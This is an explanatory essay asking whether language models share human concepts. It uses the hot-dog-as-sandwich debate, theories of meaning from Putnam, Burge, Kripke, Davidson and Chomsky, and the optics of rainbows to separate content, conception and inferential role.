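# Do language models share human concepts when people mean different things by the same words?

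## What it means to share a concept

A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a thing or a kind of thing. Someone who wonders whether there is any milk left is using a concept of milk. Speakers of one language mostly assume that they share the concepts behind its words, though philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about what it means to share a concept. The same question now arises for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as assistants. They write fluently about sandwiches, rainbows and justice. Asking whether they have "the human concept" of any of these assumes that everyone has the same one, which looks doubtful for some very ordinary words.

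Suppose Nora thinks a hot dog is a sandwich because it is a filling between two sides of bread. Tom disagrees because nobody who orders a sandwich expects to get a hot dog. They ask a language model, which answers that a hot dog fits some definitions of a sandwich but that most people would not call it one. It is unclear whether the model shares their concept of a sandwich, because Nora and Tom may not share one themselves. Polls don't establish a common concept either. In Marist Poll's *The Hot Dog Debate, August 2025* (2025), 62% of 1,542 American adults said a hot dog is not a sandwich and 38% said it is, while the oldest respondents divided almost evenly, 51% to 48%. In an outdoor furniture retailer's survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in Mental Floss' *Controversy Alert*, 56.8% said it is a sandwich. The retailer's survey probably deserves less trust than the polling institute's, but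 even in the Marist poll more than a third of respondents disagreed with the majority.

A model that always answered "no" would agree with Tom and with Marist's majority. A model that answered "no" in 62 of every 100 fresh conversations would reproduce the split, although perhaps no single person answers like that. A model could therefore match the average person without matching the differences among people, or the reverse.

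### Content, conception and cognitive significance

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main candidates: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats), or an abstract meaning that different minds can grasp. Those who favour mental representations explain sharing by comparison with words. Two minds can each hold their own instance of one type of representation, just as two speakers can each utter their own instance of the word "chair". This doesn't explain what makes two representations belong to the same type. They can be compared on several features, and can match on some but differ on others.

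The *content* of a concept is what it refers to or applies to. The content of the concept of Omaha is a city in Nebraska, and the content of the concept of a sandwich is all sandwiches. A *conception* is the set of beliefs, examples and associations that a thinker attaches to a concept. Two concepts have the same *cognitive significance* for a thinker when it seems obvious to the thinker that they are about the same thing.

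The last of these is the least familiar, and Schroeter and Schroeter give an everyday example of it in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*. A person looks at a photograph of Emmanuel Macron and thinks that he is the youngest French head of state since Napoleon, then that there is a copy of *Le Rouge et le Noir* on his desk, then that he married his drama coach. The person never checks that these thoughts are about the same man. It seems obvious and impossible to doubt that they are, and no further evidence could make it more certain. If the person instead remembers a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel and comes to suspect that he grew up to be the president, they need evidence that the two are the same man, and no amount of evidence would make this trivial in the same way.

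Two people can share content while their conceptions have little in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never been there both refer to the same city, but their beliefs about it need not be even remotely similar. Content can also stay the same while cognitive significance differs. The names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same person, yet a reader can learn something from the sentence "George Orwell is Eric Blair" and nothing from "George Orwell is George Orwell".

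In the reverse case, thoughts have the same cognitive significance but different contents. Schroeter and Schroeter adapt a story about a man who once saw the tenor Pavarotti floating in a lake. Later, without his noticing, someone moves him to a duplicate planet, where he lives for years and follows the career of a duplicate Pavarotti. One day he sees the duplicate floating in a hotel pool, remembers the lake, and marvels at the coincidence. He thinks he saw the same man both times, but he saw two different men. The story also separates conception from content, because a fan on each planet could hold word-for-word the same beliefs about "Pavarotti" while thinking of different singers.

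In the lunch example, Nora and Tom have nearly identical conceptions of a hot dog. They also take "sandwich" to name the same topic, or they would have nothing to argue about. It is harder to say whether the word has the same content for both of them. It may apply to the same foods whichever of them uses it, in which case one of them is wrong, or each may use it for a slightly different class of foods, in which case both are right. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a speaker's surroundings or community, can more easily accept the first answer. Internalists, who hold that what is inside the speaker's mind fixes meaning, are under more pressure to accept the second.

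### Three senses of "the same concept"

The claim that a model has the human concept of a sandwich could therefore mean that its concept has the same *content* as people's, that a similar *conception* goes with it, or that it plays the same *role in inference*. A concept's role in inference consists of what leads a thinker to apply it, what follows once it applies, and how it connects with other concepts.

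Cognitive significance does not give us another sense of "sharing a concept", because it is primarily a relation within one mind. Between people, the shared word connects their thoughts. On Schroeter and Schroeter's account, a hearer's language processing automatically groups what another speaker says about "Macron" with the hearer's own thoughts about Macron. The same presumably happens when a person reads a model's answer about sandwiches. But it would happen whatever produced the answer, so the reader's feeling of being on the same topic as the machine is no evidence that they share a concept.

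Content is the sense that Schroeter and Schroeter care most about. To share a concept in this sense, they require that speakers be linked by an unbroken chain of uses, each treated as being on the same topic as the last, and that their understandings be close enough for one referent to fit them all. The understandings need not match, since a person's understanding of Macron changes all the time while the topic stays the same. A sceptic could deny that he is president, or even human, and still be talking about him. The use of the name "Madagascar" does not meet the second requirement. In the usual telling, it referred to a region of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island. The chain never broke, but early and late speakers were gathering information about different places, so they did not share a concept in the strict sense.

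Requiring a word to have exactly the same role for two people is too strict a test of whether they share a concept. If the role includes every inference a speaker makes with the word, no two people would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism explains that "squirrel" connects with "animal", "animal" with "koala" and "koala" with "Australia", so a difference of belief anywhere changes the role of every word. Nora and Tom could not even disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, because "a hot dog is a sandwich" would express one claim when she said it and another when he did.

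A natural response is to require only similar inferential roles rather than identical ones. On this view, a husband and wife mean nearly the same by "cat" because both infer that cats are mammals and make good pets. But counting those inferences as shared assumes that the couple mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which is also in doubt. One repair is to count two inferences as the same when their words have the same content, but then we must compare contents before we can compare roles. Another is to compare only what matters on a given occasion. When one person offers another sugar for coffee, they need to agree only about its taste, colour and texture, whatever else each believes about sugar.

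Combining the two gives a usable standard. Two thinkers give a concept the same role, for a stated purpose, if they draw the same relevant conclusions from it in words whose content nobody disputes. Nora and Tom meet this standard when they plan a picnic and hear that there will be sandwiches, since both conclude that there will be bread. They fail it when the café gives them a voucher for any sandwich, because they disagree about what the voucher covers. The standard is harder to apply when people disagree about which conclusions are relevant, as they often do in a dispute.

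### Which evidence bears on which sense

To gather evidence about the content of a concept, an experimenter can start by presenting hot dogs, tacos, wraps and open-faced toast and recording where a person or a model applies the word "sandwich". Two parties who agree on every case tested may still differ on others, and disagreement does not prove a difference of content, since one party may be mistaken. So it also matters where the speaker's use of the word came from, and whether the speaker shows deference, a readiness to let others, usually experts, correct that use. In Nora and Tom's case, the authorities they might defer to disagree. According to Mental Floss, the head of marketing at Oscar Mayer, a hot dog maker, said in 2017 that the hot dog was a sandwich, and the National Hot Dog and Sausage Council declared in 2018 that it was not.

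Conceptions are easier to study. Researchers can collect ratings, lists of features, judgements of similarity and free associations, and compare a model's responses with one person's or with the average across many people. A close match is good evidence of a similar conception, but it does not by itself establish that the content is the same, as the two Pavarottis show.

Testing whether a concept plays the same role in a model's inferences as in a person's requires questions about consequences, particularly in unfamiliar cases, and sometimes an examination of the model's internal workings. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On one test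 LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. But only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, so only EQUATION can handle a time missing from the table, or give the figure for the Moon once someone changes *g*. Judging understanding by the test score alone would miss this advantage. A model might likewise have stored many sentences about hot dogs and sandwiches, or it might work from something like bread and filling, and a question about a sausage between two waffles would test the difference better than another question about hot dogs.

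Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such differences directly by probing the inside of a trained network. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that recent findings of this kind make it hard to maintain that language models merely imitate linguistic patterns, but only when the findings are interpreted within a theory of what understanding is. Findings about a network's internals do not by themselves establish which sense of "same concept" they support.

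A child who sorts sandwiches correctly can usually also say what they are for, so when a person shares a concept in one sense, we can often assume they share it in the others. This may not hold for models. The abstract of an unreviewed talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a model's good result on one kind of test is weaker evidence about the others than a person's would be, and each sense of sharing needs its own evidence.

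### Semantic models and modelling practices

Nora and Tom know the same facts about hot dogs, so another fact about sausages or buns probably won't settle their argument. They differ in the picture of the world they bring to the word. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, treat a word's meaning as a pointer to some part of a person's knowledge of the world. When someone shouts "Watch out for the car", the word "car" gives the hearer access to what cars look like, where they go and why they are dangerous. A speaker's *semantic model* is the working picture they use to apply a word. It covers what there is, what counts as a case, and what follows from it. It includes the speaker's conception of sandwiches and also the wider scheme in which sandwiches are one kind among others. Nora's scheme sorts foods by how people put them together, while Tom's sorts them by how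 people order and serve them.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* describes how words might attach to a person's model of the world. A child who sees a lot of teddy bears forms a variable for them, and when someone later says "teddy bear", the word attaches to that existing variable. The post's authors accept this description but point out that, as a consequence, it is unclear what it would mean for a variable in one mind to agree with a variable in another if the two minds' models work quite differently inside. Another commenter suggests that people's need to communicate pushes them towards pictures of the world that others can use too.

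A *modelling practice* is a community's habits of dividing up, counting and describing the world, which its members learn along with the language. Some of these habits serve a definite purpose. In *On the Importance of Engaging Students in Crafting Definitions*, Little and Elliott (2017) quote a New York tax definition of "sandwich" that includes hot dogs and even a buttered bagel. They presume that its drafters had reasons to make the category wide. Tom could use that definition at a tax office without changing his mind about hot dogs, so a single speaker can take part in more than one practice. Whole languages also differ. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) note that scholars have found substantial variation in how languages divide up nature, colour and kinship. In their own comparison, they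 found that languages organise words more similarly within such domains than across them.

### How a language model learns from many speakers at once

Developers first train a network on text by a great many writers. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next would have received a higher probability. Some of the writers use "sandwich" as Nora does, some as Tom does, and some are drafting tax rules. If, after certain opening words, 62 writers in 100 go on to deny that a hot dog is a sandwich, the network gets the best long-run score by giving that continuation a probability of 62%. The score improves further if the network detects signs of which usage is in play, so training favours sensitivity to many usages over the adoption of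 one. To turn the network into an assistant, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which is known as preference tuning. Chen and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a language model combined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that strengthens the kinds of answer that people rate highly. The ratings can favour one style of reply without removing what the network learned from all those writers. When the assistant tells Nora and Tom that a hot dog fits some definitions but that most people would not call it a sandwich, the answer may reflect what raters like as much as any single semantic model of sandwiches.

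## What fixes the meaning of a word

Whether Nora and Tom mean the same thing by "sandwich" depends on what gives a word its meaning. Internalists think meaning depends only on what is in the speaker's mind. Externalists think it also depends on something outside the mind, such as the things around the speaker, experts, or whoever first used the word.

Externalism seems to have won over most philosophers, judging by the philosopher Sarah Sawyer's remark to the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now." But the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued against it for decades, with examples that use ordinary words.

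### Chomsky's London and water

"London is on the Thames" is about a place, "London is worried about rents" is about the people who live there, and "London burned in 1666" is about buildings. A speaker can combine these senses by saying that London is so miserable and polluted that the government should demolish it and rebuild it a hundred miles away. Nobody would have trouble understanding this. The people are miserable, the air is polluted and the buildings would be demolished, but the rebuilt city could still be London in a new location with new buildings.

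Chomsky concludes from cases like this that a word like "London" does not label an object in the world. If it did, that object would have to feel miserable, fill with smoke, be demolished and reappear elsewhere. No population, piece of land or collection of buildings can do all of that, yet speakers use the name without confusion and without believing in any such strange object. In his view, the word gives speakers a range of perspectives on the world, and they choose among them as they talk. "Book" works in much the same way. Two people who borrow separate copies of *Middlemarch* have borrowed the same book if we are counting novels, but different books if we are counting physical copies.

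Chemistry alone doesn't determine what people call "water", even though the word seems to name H₂O. A cup of weak tea and a muddy river are both H₂O with impurities. People call the liquid in the river water and the liquid in the cup tea, even if the river has more impurities. Where the liquid came from and what people do with it also affect what they call it.

Chomsky accepts that people use words to talk about the world, but denies that the words themselves stand in a fixed relation to things in it. Semanticists postulate a relation called "refer", which Kobele explains in the course notes *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)* connects expressions such as "London" with mathematical entities in a domain that the theorist stipulates. Chomsky finds such theories interesting and explanatory, but their success doesn't show that the word "London" is attached to a city, because the entities they connect it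 with are mathematical. According to Vecsey's *Chomsky's London* (2021), Chomsky would restrict semantics to the information in a speaker's "I-language", the knowledge of language in that individual's mind.

An externalist could answer that a city is an unusual object, one that can change its location, inhabitants or buildings and remain the same city. This seems reasonable, but it requires an account of how much change a city can survive. That account would have to come from how people establish, govern and move cities, not from geology. The externalist can then keep London as an object, but what counts as the same London depends on how people model cities.

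### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) argues that two traditional assumptions cannot both be true. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that the meaning determines the word's *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. By "psychological state" Putnam means one that doesn't require anything to exist besides the person in it. Ordinary jealousy doesn't qualify, because it requires somebody to be jealous of. If both assumptions held, a word would have the same extension for any two people in exactly the same psychological state.

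Putnam then imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the planet's English speakers call it "water". Visitors from Earth who analysed the liquid would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. In 1750, chemists on neither planet could have told the two liquids apart. Suppose an Earth speaker of that time, Oscar, had an exact counterpart on Twin Earth, with the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word was true of H₂O and his counterpart's of XYZ, although scientists would need about another fifty years to find this out. The two men were in the same psychological state but their words had different extensions, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

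Someone might object that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies by considering how people explain the word. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water", which doesn't mean that anything resembling the contents of the glass is water. It means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this, provided that the glass contains what people normally call water. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the explanation. Putnam states the rule for all possible worlds, or ways things could have been:

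> In every possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker points to in the *actual* world.

Putnam's rule always takes the sample of water from the actual world. A rival reading instead compares *x* with the liquid in the speaker's glass in the possible world *W*, so XYZ would count as water in any world where it filled the glasses. Discovering what counts as the same liquid as the sample may take a great deal of research, so people can use the word perfectly well while knowing nothing about what determines its extension.

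Putnam's account relies on a claim about what speakers intend. He imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold but that a modern chemist could. In his view, Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. Putnam thinks that if Archimedes had seen it melt or conduct differently from his other samples, he would have concluded only that it might not be gold. But Putnam is sure that if someone had also told him its molecular structure was different, he would have agreed that it wasn't. Putnam concedes that someone could dispute these facts. If Archimedes had replied that the metal passed all the usual tests and that this was all it took to be gold, Putnam's account would not fit his word for gold.

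Putnam's other main example is about elms and beeches. He can't tell them apart, and he says his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. When he says "elm" he is still talking about elms, because other speakers can tell the difference. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. People who wear or sell gold rings need the word "gold", but they can leave it to a few experts to test whether a ring is really gold. Putnam suggests that many words are like steamships, which need a crew, though philosophers have thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use.

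A community of speakers has to settle whose judgement counts and what makes two things the same. Putnam says that two liquids are the same if they agree in their *important* physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Usually the underlying structure is what matters, but "water" may mean the pure substance in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. If we found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, Putnam thinks the context would determine whether they were tigers. He also thinks that if XYZ, his imaginary liquid that resembles water, had been as plentiful on Earth as H₂O, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water, just as jadeite and nephrite are both jade despite their different chemistry.

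These concessions bring Putnam closer to Chomsky than his line that meanings "just ain't in the head" suggests. Putnam's theory already allows people's interests to determine which properties matter, so the tea example doesn't refute it. But he thinks that once those interests are settled, the world determines what the word is true of, whether or not anyone knows it.

Putnam's account can't settle Nora and Tom's argument, because they disagree about which properties matter, and sandwiches have no shared chemistry to discover. Putnam does extend his account to artefacts. He thinks that if we cut pencils open and found that all of them had always been living organisms, we could say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, so being an artefact isn't simply part of what "pencil" means. But it is hard to think of a discovery about hot dogs that would change Nora's or Tom's mind. Putnam says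 that where things share no hidden structure, their superficial features become decisive, and Nora and Tom can already see those.

### The arthritis patient

Twin Earth concerns substances, but Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that a difference in the community alone can change what people think as well as what their words mean. His example is a patient whom later writers, such as Segal in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, often call Alf.

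Alf has many true beliefs about arthritis. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and stiff joints are a symptom of it. One day he tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Alf is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

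Burge then asks us to imagine Alf living the same life up to the appointment, with the same body and pains, hearing and saying the same words. The only difference is that the doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh. In this community the word does not mean arthritis. Alf has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true. Alf is the same inside in both cases, so the contents of his thoughts must depend partly on the people around him.

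Burge's argument depends mostly on Alf deferring to the doctor and treating the doctor's remark as correcting a belief about arthritis. An internalist can say instead that Alf had a wider notion of his own, learned from the doctor that other people use the word more narrowly, and changed his vocabulary to match. Both descriptions fit what he did. Burge's is probably closer to what most patients would say afterwards, that they had been wrong about their thigh. But if Alf had shrugged and gone on talking about the arthritis in his thigh, the internalist's description would fit better. Deference also gives two speakers the same content only if they defer to the same people, or to people who agree. Nora and Tom have no equivalent of Alf's doctor and dictionary, because the sausage company and the trade council they could defer to contradict each other.

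Burge later applied his conclusion to Twin Earth in *Other Bodies*. Putnam had said that Oscar and his counterpart had the same thoughts, and had compared "water" with words like "I" and "here", which pick out different things in different contexts. Burge replies that an English speaker's word "water" applies to the same stuff everywhere, so when two duplicates on the two planets each hope that there is some "water" within twenty miles, they are hoping for different things. He contrasts this with a man who believes that the apple in front of him is wholesome. If an identical-looking rotten apple had been there instead, the man's belief would have been false, but its content would have been the same. People drink water, so they can't be physical duplicates of people who drink XYZ, but Burge points out that the argument works equally well with aluminium, which the duplicates need never have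 swallowed.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that a name can refer to a person even when what the speaker believes about that person is false. He concludes that the description theory, on which a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it, often gives the wrong answer. Suppose someone's only belief about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, the speaker's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt. Kripke thinks the speaker is still talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

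People can also refer to a person they know little about. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be unable to say what a Feynman diagram is, or how Feynman differs from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. They may not even remember who first mentioned the name to them. They can still refer to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him.

In Kripke's picture, someone first gives a name to its bearer in an "initial baptism", and others then pick the name up and pass it on. Holton (2005) states in a lecture handout that, to continue this chain, each person who learns the name must intend to use it for whoever their source used it for. If I hear of Napoleon and give his name to my pet aardvark, I don't meet this condition, and I start a new chain. Someone who thinks descriptions fix what a name refers to can choose ones that fit the right man more reliably,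 such as "the person called Aristotle" or "the person widely believed to have taught Alexander", but the first only helps if something else already determines whom people call Aristotle.

The chain allows people with completely different beliefs to refer to the same person, but it too depends on what people do. Someone must have meant to name the whole river, not just the bend in front of them, and everyone who used the name afterwards must have meant to use it for the same thing. People can fail to carry out these intentions without noticing, as happened with Madagascar. The first act of naming also needs something to name, so things that do not exist yet are a difficult case.

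*Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, an essay on Chomsky, explains why these intentions matter so much to externalists. If speakers intend to refer to whatever the experts refer to, or to whatever was first given the name, their words refer to the same thing however much their conceptions of it differ. Chomsky rejects both accounts. Judging by the examples, people's words do refer to the same thing when they have such intentions and those intentions pick out the same thing. These conditions very plausibly hold for "Feynman" and "elm", but less plausibly for "sandwich".

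### A word's place in a whole model

The most obvious difference between Nora and Tom is that they draw different conclusions, and externalists say comparatively little about this. Conceptual-role theorists start with that difference, and hold that a word gets its meaning from the inferences a thinker makes with it. This works very well for "and". Anyone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet", and infers each of those from the combined sentence, means *and*, whatever else they believe.

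"Sandwich" has no such short list. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that unless there is a principled way to say which inferences count towards meaning, all of them must count. The problem of the squirrels and koalas then returns, because any difference in belief changes a word's role, and so no two people mean the same thing by any word.

The same reasoning applies to one person at two times. If Tom reads an article about buns and decides that hot dogs are sandwiches, he has not strictly changed his mind, because the sentence he accepts today expresses a different claim from the one he rejected yesterday. Psychological generalisations would also fail. The generalisation that people who think they have run out of milk tend to buy some could not cover two people, because no two people would have the same thought about milk. Fodor and Lepore take results like these as a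 reason to doubt that meaning is conceptual role.

One reply is that people only need to mean *similar* things, but a threshold of similarity can't define sameness of meaning. This is true even if we solve the earlier problem, that counting shared inferences assumes the other words in them have the same meaning. Suppose two roles are similar enough if they share at least eight inferences out of ten. Ann and Bea share eight, and so do Bea and Cal. If the two inferences Bea doesn't share with Ann are different from the two she doesn't share with Cal, Ann and Cal may share only six. Ann then means the same as Bea, and Bea means the same as Cal, but Ann doesn't mean the same as Cal. If sameness of meaning worked like that, a rumour could pass through a whole town with each listener understanding the previous speaker and still end up as a different claim.

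Rumours do sometimes drift in this way, so the reply may describe much ordinary talk fairly well. Similarity is enough for planning a picnic, and usually for predicting what someone will do, but it isn't enough to make two people contradict each other. If Nora asserts one claim and Tom denies a different but closely similar one, both can be right, and the café still doesn't know whether to accept the voucher.

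The other main reply is that only a *core* of the role, traditionally a definition, fixes a word's meaning. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical theory of concepts, BACHELOR is composed of UNMARRIED and MAN, and being both is necessary and sufficient for being a bachelor. Two people who share this definition could then disagree about everything else to do with bachelors and still mean the same thing by the word.

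The core is hard to find. Putnam reviews the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument against "analytic" sentences, which are supposed to be true by virtue of meaning alone. According to this argument, we can't identify analytic sentences by people's refusal to give them up. People are just as reluctant to give up the conservation of energy, which nobody would call a matter of definition, and in real science such reluctance is a matter of degree. Asking trained informants which sentences are analytic doesn't help either, because we learn only which sentences they call "analytic", not what the word means. Putnam thinks Quine went too far and that some sentences are analytic, but he would not expect to find many, since he thinks even "pencils are artefacts" could turn out to be false.

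Putnam proposes a more modest version of the core reply. He says that speakers must know a *stereotype*, a standard idea of what a typical member of a kind is like, before their community counts them as having acquired the word. English speakers have to know that tigers are typically striped. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word. The stereotype need not be true of every tiger, since albino tigers are still tigers, and it may even mislead. According to Putnam, pure gold is nearly white, but stereotypical gold is yellow because people mostly see it in jewellery that contains copper.

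Communities differ in what a speaker must know to count as understanding a word. Putnam imagines a tribe that requires everyone to be able to tell elms from beeches, and says that translating their words as "elm" and "beech" would be only approximately correct.

A stereotype does seem to be the kind of core that people share, and anyone can find out what it contains by asking around. But it doesn't determine the extension, as Putnam's own "elm" example shows, so it can't replace the other half of his theory. Nora and Tom both pass the test, because they know that a typical sandwich is two slices of bread with something between them. They disagree about how far the word extends beyond the typical case, which the stereotype doesn't settle.

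### Agreement reached in conversation

Every view so far except Chomsky's relies on something that speakers share before they start talking. Davidson argues in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* that understanding does not require this. The title is a line spoken by Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who constantly uses the wrong word. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and people understand her.

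Davidson uses *first meaning* to refer, roughly, to the literal meaning that a hearer has to grasp before working out any metaphor, hint or joke. He lists three plausible principles about it: it is *systematic*, so people can work out new sentences from their parts; it is *shared* between speaker and hearer; and it is *prepared*, meaning that both have learned it in advance as a matter of convention. He keeps the first two and argues that the third is incompatible with them.

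His argument depends on a distinction between a *prior theory* and a *passing theory*. By "theory" he means a way of interpreting a speaker, whether or not anyone could write it down. A hearer's prior theory is how they are prepared to interpret the speaker before an utterance, and their passing theory is how they do interpret it. A speaker's prior theory is what they believe the hearer's prior theory to be, and their passing theory is the one they intend the hearer to use. In Mrs Malaprop's case, the hearer starts with a prior theory on which "epitaph" means *epitaph*. Because the sentence would then be absurd, and "epitaph" sounds like "epithet", the hearer arrives at a passing theory on which it means *epithet*. Mrs Malaprop meant *epithet*, so their passing theories coincide and communication succeeds.

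The speaker and hearer must share the passing theory, but neither could have learned it in advance, since it may apply only to this utterance. They did learn their prior theories in advance, but they need not share them. Davidson concludes that nothing is both shared and learned in advance in the way the usual picture of a language requires. He adds that malapropisms are only an extreme case of something ordinary. Hearers also adjust when they learn a nickname or the name of a new baby or visitor, and most people interpret an old friend differently from a stranger.

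This does not allow speakers to mean whatever they like. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". Davidson says Humpty Dumpty can't have meant this when he first said it, because he knew Alice had no way of working it out. But a philosopher who ends an article on the subject with "There's glory for you" can mean a knock-down argument, because readers know the story.

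Davidson shows convincingly that people can communicate without having learned the same meanings. It is less clear that they could do so most of the time. He grants that it is enormously convenient that many people speak alike, and that when we order a cup of coffee from someone we know little about, we can only assume that they will understand our words in the standard way. Someone who overhears a conversation can't ask a question, and the speakers aren't adjusting to them, so they have to rely mostly on the meanings they already know. The same is true of anyone who reads a letter addressed to someone else.

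Davidson also sets aside correct usage, meaning what a good dictionary or a panel of experts would say, as philosophically uninteresting. But correct usage matters to people who have to decide what a voucher covers. After ten minutes, Nora and Tom each know exactly how the other uses "sandwich" and can interpret each other perfectly, but they still disagree about whether the voucher applies.

### What the views predict for two speakers

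Suppose Ruth, a forester, is talking about elms with her neighbour Sam, who knows only that an elm is some sort of tree. Putnam and Burge would say that they mean the same thing by "elm", so if Sam calls the beech in his garden an elm, he should accept Ruth's correction. Kripke's account gives the same result for names, so Ruth and Sam can both talk about Feynman even if Sam thinks he was a chemist. A strict conceptual-role theorist has to say that Ruth and Sam mean different things by "elm". One who requires only similar roles would say that they mean the same thing for some purposes, such as finding shade, but perhaps not for others, such as choosing timber. Chomsky would say that they have overlapping I-languages, and that there is no further fact about whether the word refers to the same trees for both. Davidson would expect them to understand each other once Ruth realises how little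 Sam means to convey by the word.

The externalist prediction looks best here, because Sam probably will take it back. With Nora and Tom, externalists can predict very little until they know whom the two would defer to. If both would accept a ruling from the same authority, they already mean the same thing and one of them is mistaken. If Nora would accept only a ruling based on how people put the food together, and Tom only one based on how they order it, nothing in their surroundings gives the word the same meaning for both. The internalist view that they are using slightly different concepts then becomes more attractive. Chomsky would also expect each of them to use the word differently on different occasions. For example, Tom might count hot dogs as sandwiches when he is working out how much bread to buy.

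Some of these predictions are about behaviour, so an experimenter could test them by recording who retracts a claim after a correction, whose correction they accept, and whether one person's use of a word changes with the task. The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the results. Suppose Nora and Tom understand each other, but both refuse to defer and they go on sorting hot dogs differently. Davidson can say they have understood each other completely, while a strict conceptual-role theorist will say they have never meant the same thing.

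## Rainbows

Unlike sandwiches, rainbows have a hidden structure for experts to discover. Physicists can explain in detail how sunlight and rain produce them. But people who accept this explanation still disagree about what the word "rainbow" names. Two people who know the same optics can stand side by side and disagree about whether they are looking at the same rainbow.

### The optics

To see a rainbow, a person needs the sun behind them and rain in front of them. René Descartes worked out the main part of the explanation in 1637. When sunlight hits a raindrop, some of it bends as it enters, reflects off the back of the drop, and bends again on its way out. If a ray meets the surface at an angle *i* from the perpendicular, it continues inside at a smaller angle *r*, and for water sin *i* is about 4/3 of sin *r*. The ray leaves the drop at an angle of 4*r* − 2*i* from the direction back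 towards the sun. This is about 35° when *i* is 40°, and about 30° when *i* is 80°. But rays with *i* between 55° and 65° leave at about 41° to 42°, so the returning light is brightest at those angles.

An observer therefore sees bright drops about 42° away from the point opposite the sun, where the shadow of their head falls. Water bends each colour by a slightly different amount, which spreads the bow into a band, and Arizona State University's *Rainbows* gives its range as 40.6° to 42°. The drops that send red light to an observer lie on a cone with its tip at the observer's eye, according to course notes from the University of Washington.

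The drops can be at any distance along this cone. Two people driving near Knoxville, Tennessee, reported seeing a single arc formed partly in the spray from the vehicles in front and partly in rain that seemed miles away (Atmospheric Optics, *How far is the rainbow?*). Sighting the bow from two separate positions doesn't reveal its distance either, because the sun is so far away that its rays, and therefore the lines of sight to the bow, are almost parallel. The physicist Simanek (2017), in *Chasing Rainbows, Part 2*, concludes that even a rangefinder a mile wide would place the bow close to infinity.

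Suppose Nora sees one end of a rainbow come down in front of a church. Tom stands fifty metres to her right. His line of sight to the end of the bow is parallel to hers, so he sees it come down in front of the pub fifty metres to the right of the church, and the light reaching him comes from different drops.

### What a rainbow could be

We can compare accounts of what "rainbow" refers to by asking where a rainbow is, whether Nora and Tom see the same one, whether it exists when nobody is looking, and whether the one they see ten minutes later is the same one.

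A rainbow appears against a different part of the cloud whenever the observer moves. The philosopher of science van Fraassen (2001) explains in *Constructive Empiricism Now* that it therefore cannot be a coloured part of the cloud, and that no shining arch stands above the earth either. If a rainbow were an object in the sky, it would be somewhere in the rain, both observers would see it, and it would stay there until it disappeared.

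People have also thought of rainbows as different kinds of object. According to *Towards an Ontology of the Rainbow* (Iida, 2013), people in ancient China often called them big snakes in the sky, perhaps because a rainbow seems to follow anyone who tries to get away from it. The ancient Greeks represented the rainbow as the goddess Iris. Someone who believed in her could say that everyone has only ever seen the same rainbow, because there is only one Iris and she can leave the world between showers. Such a believer would recognise rainbows as easily as we do but count them differently.

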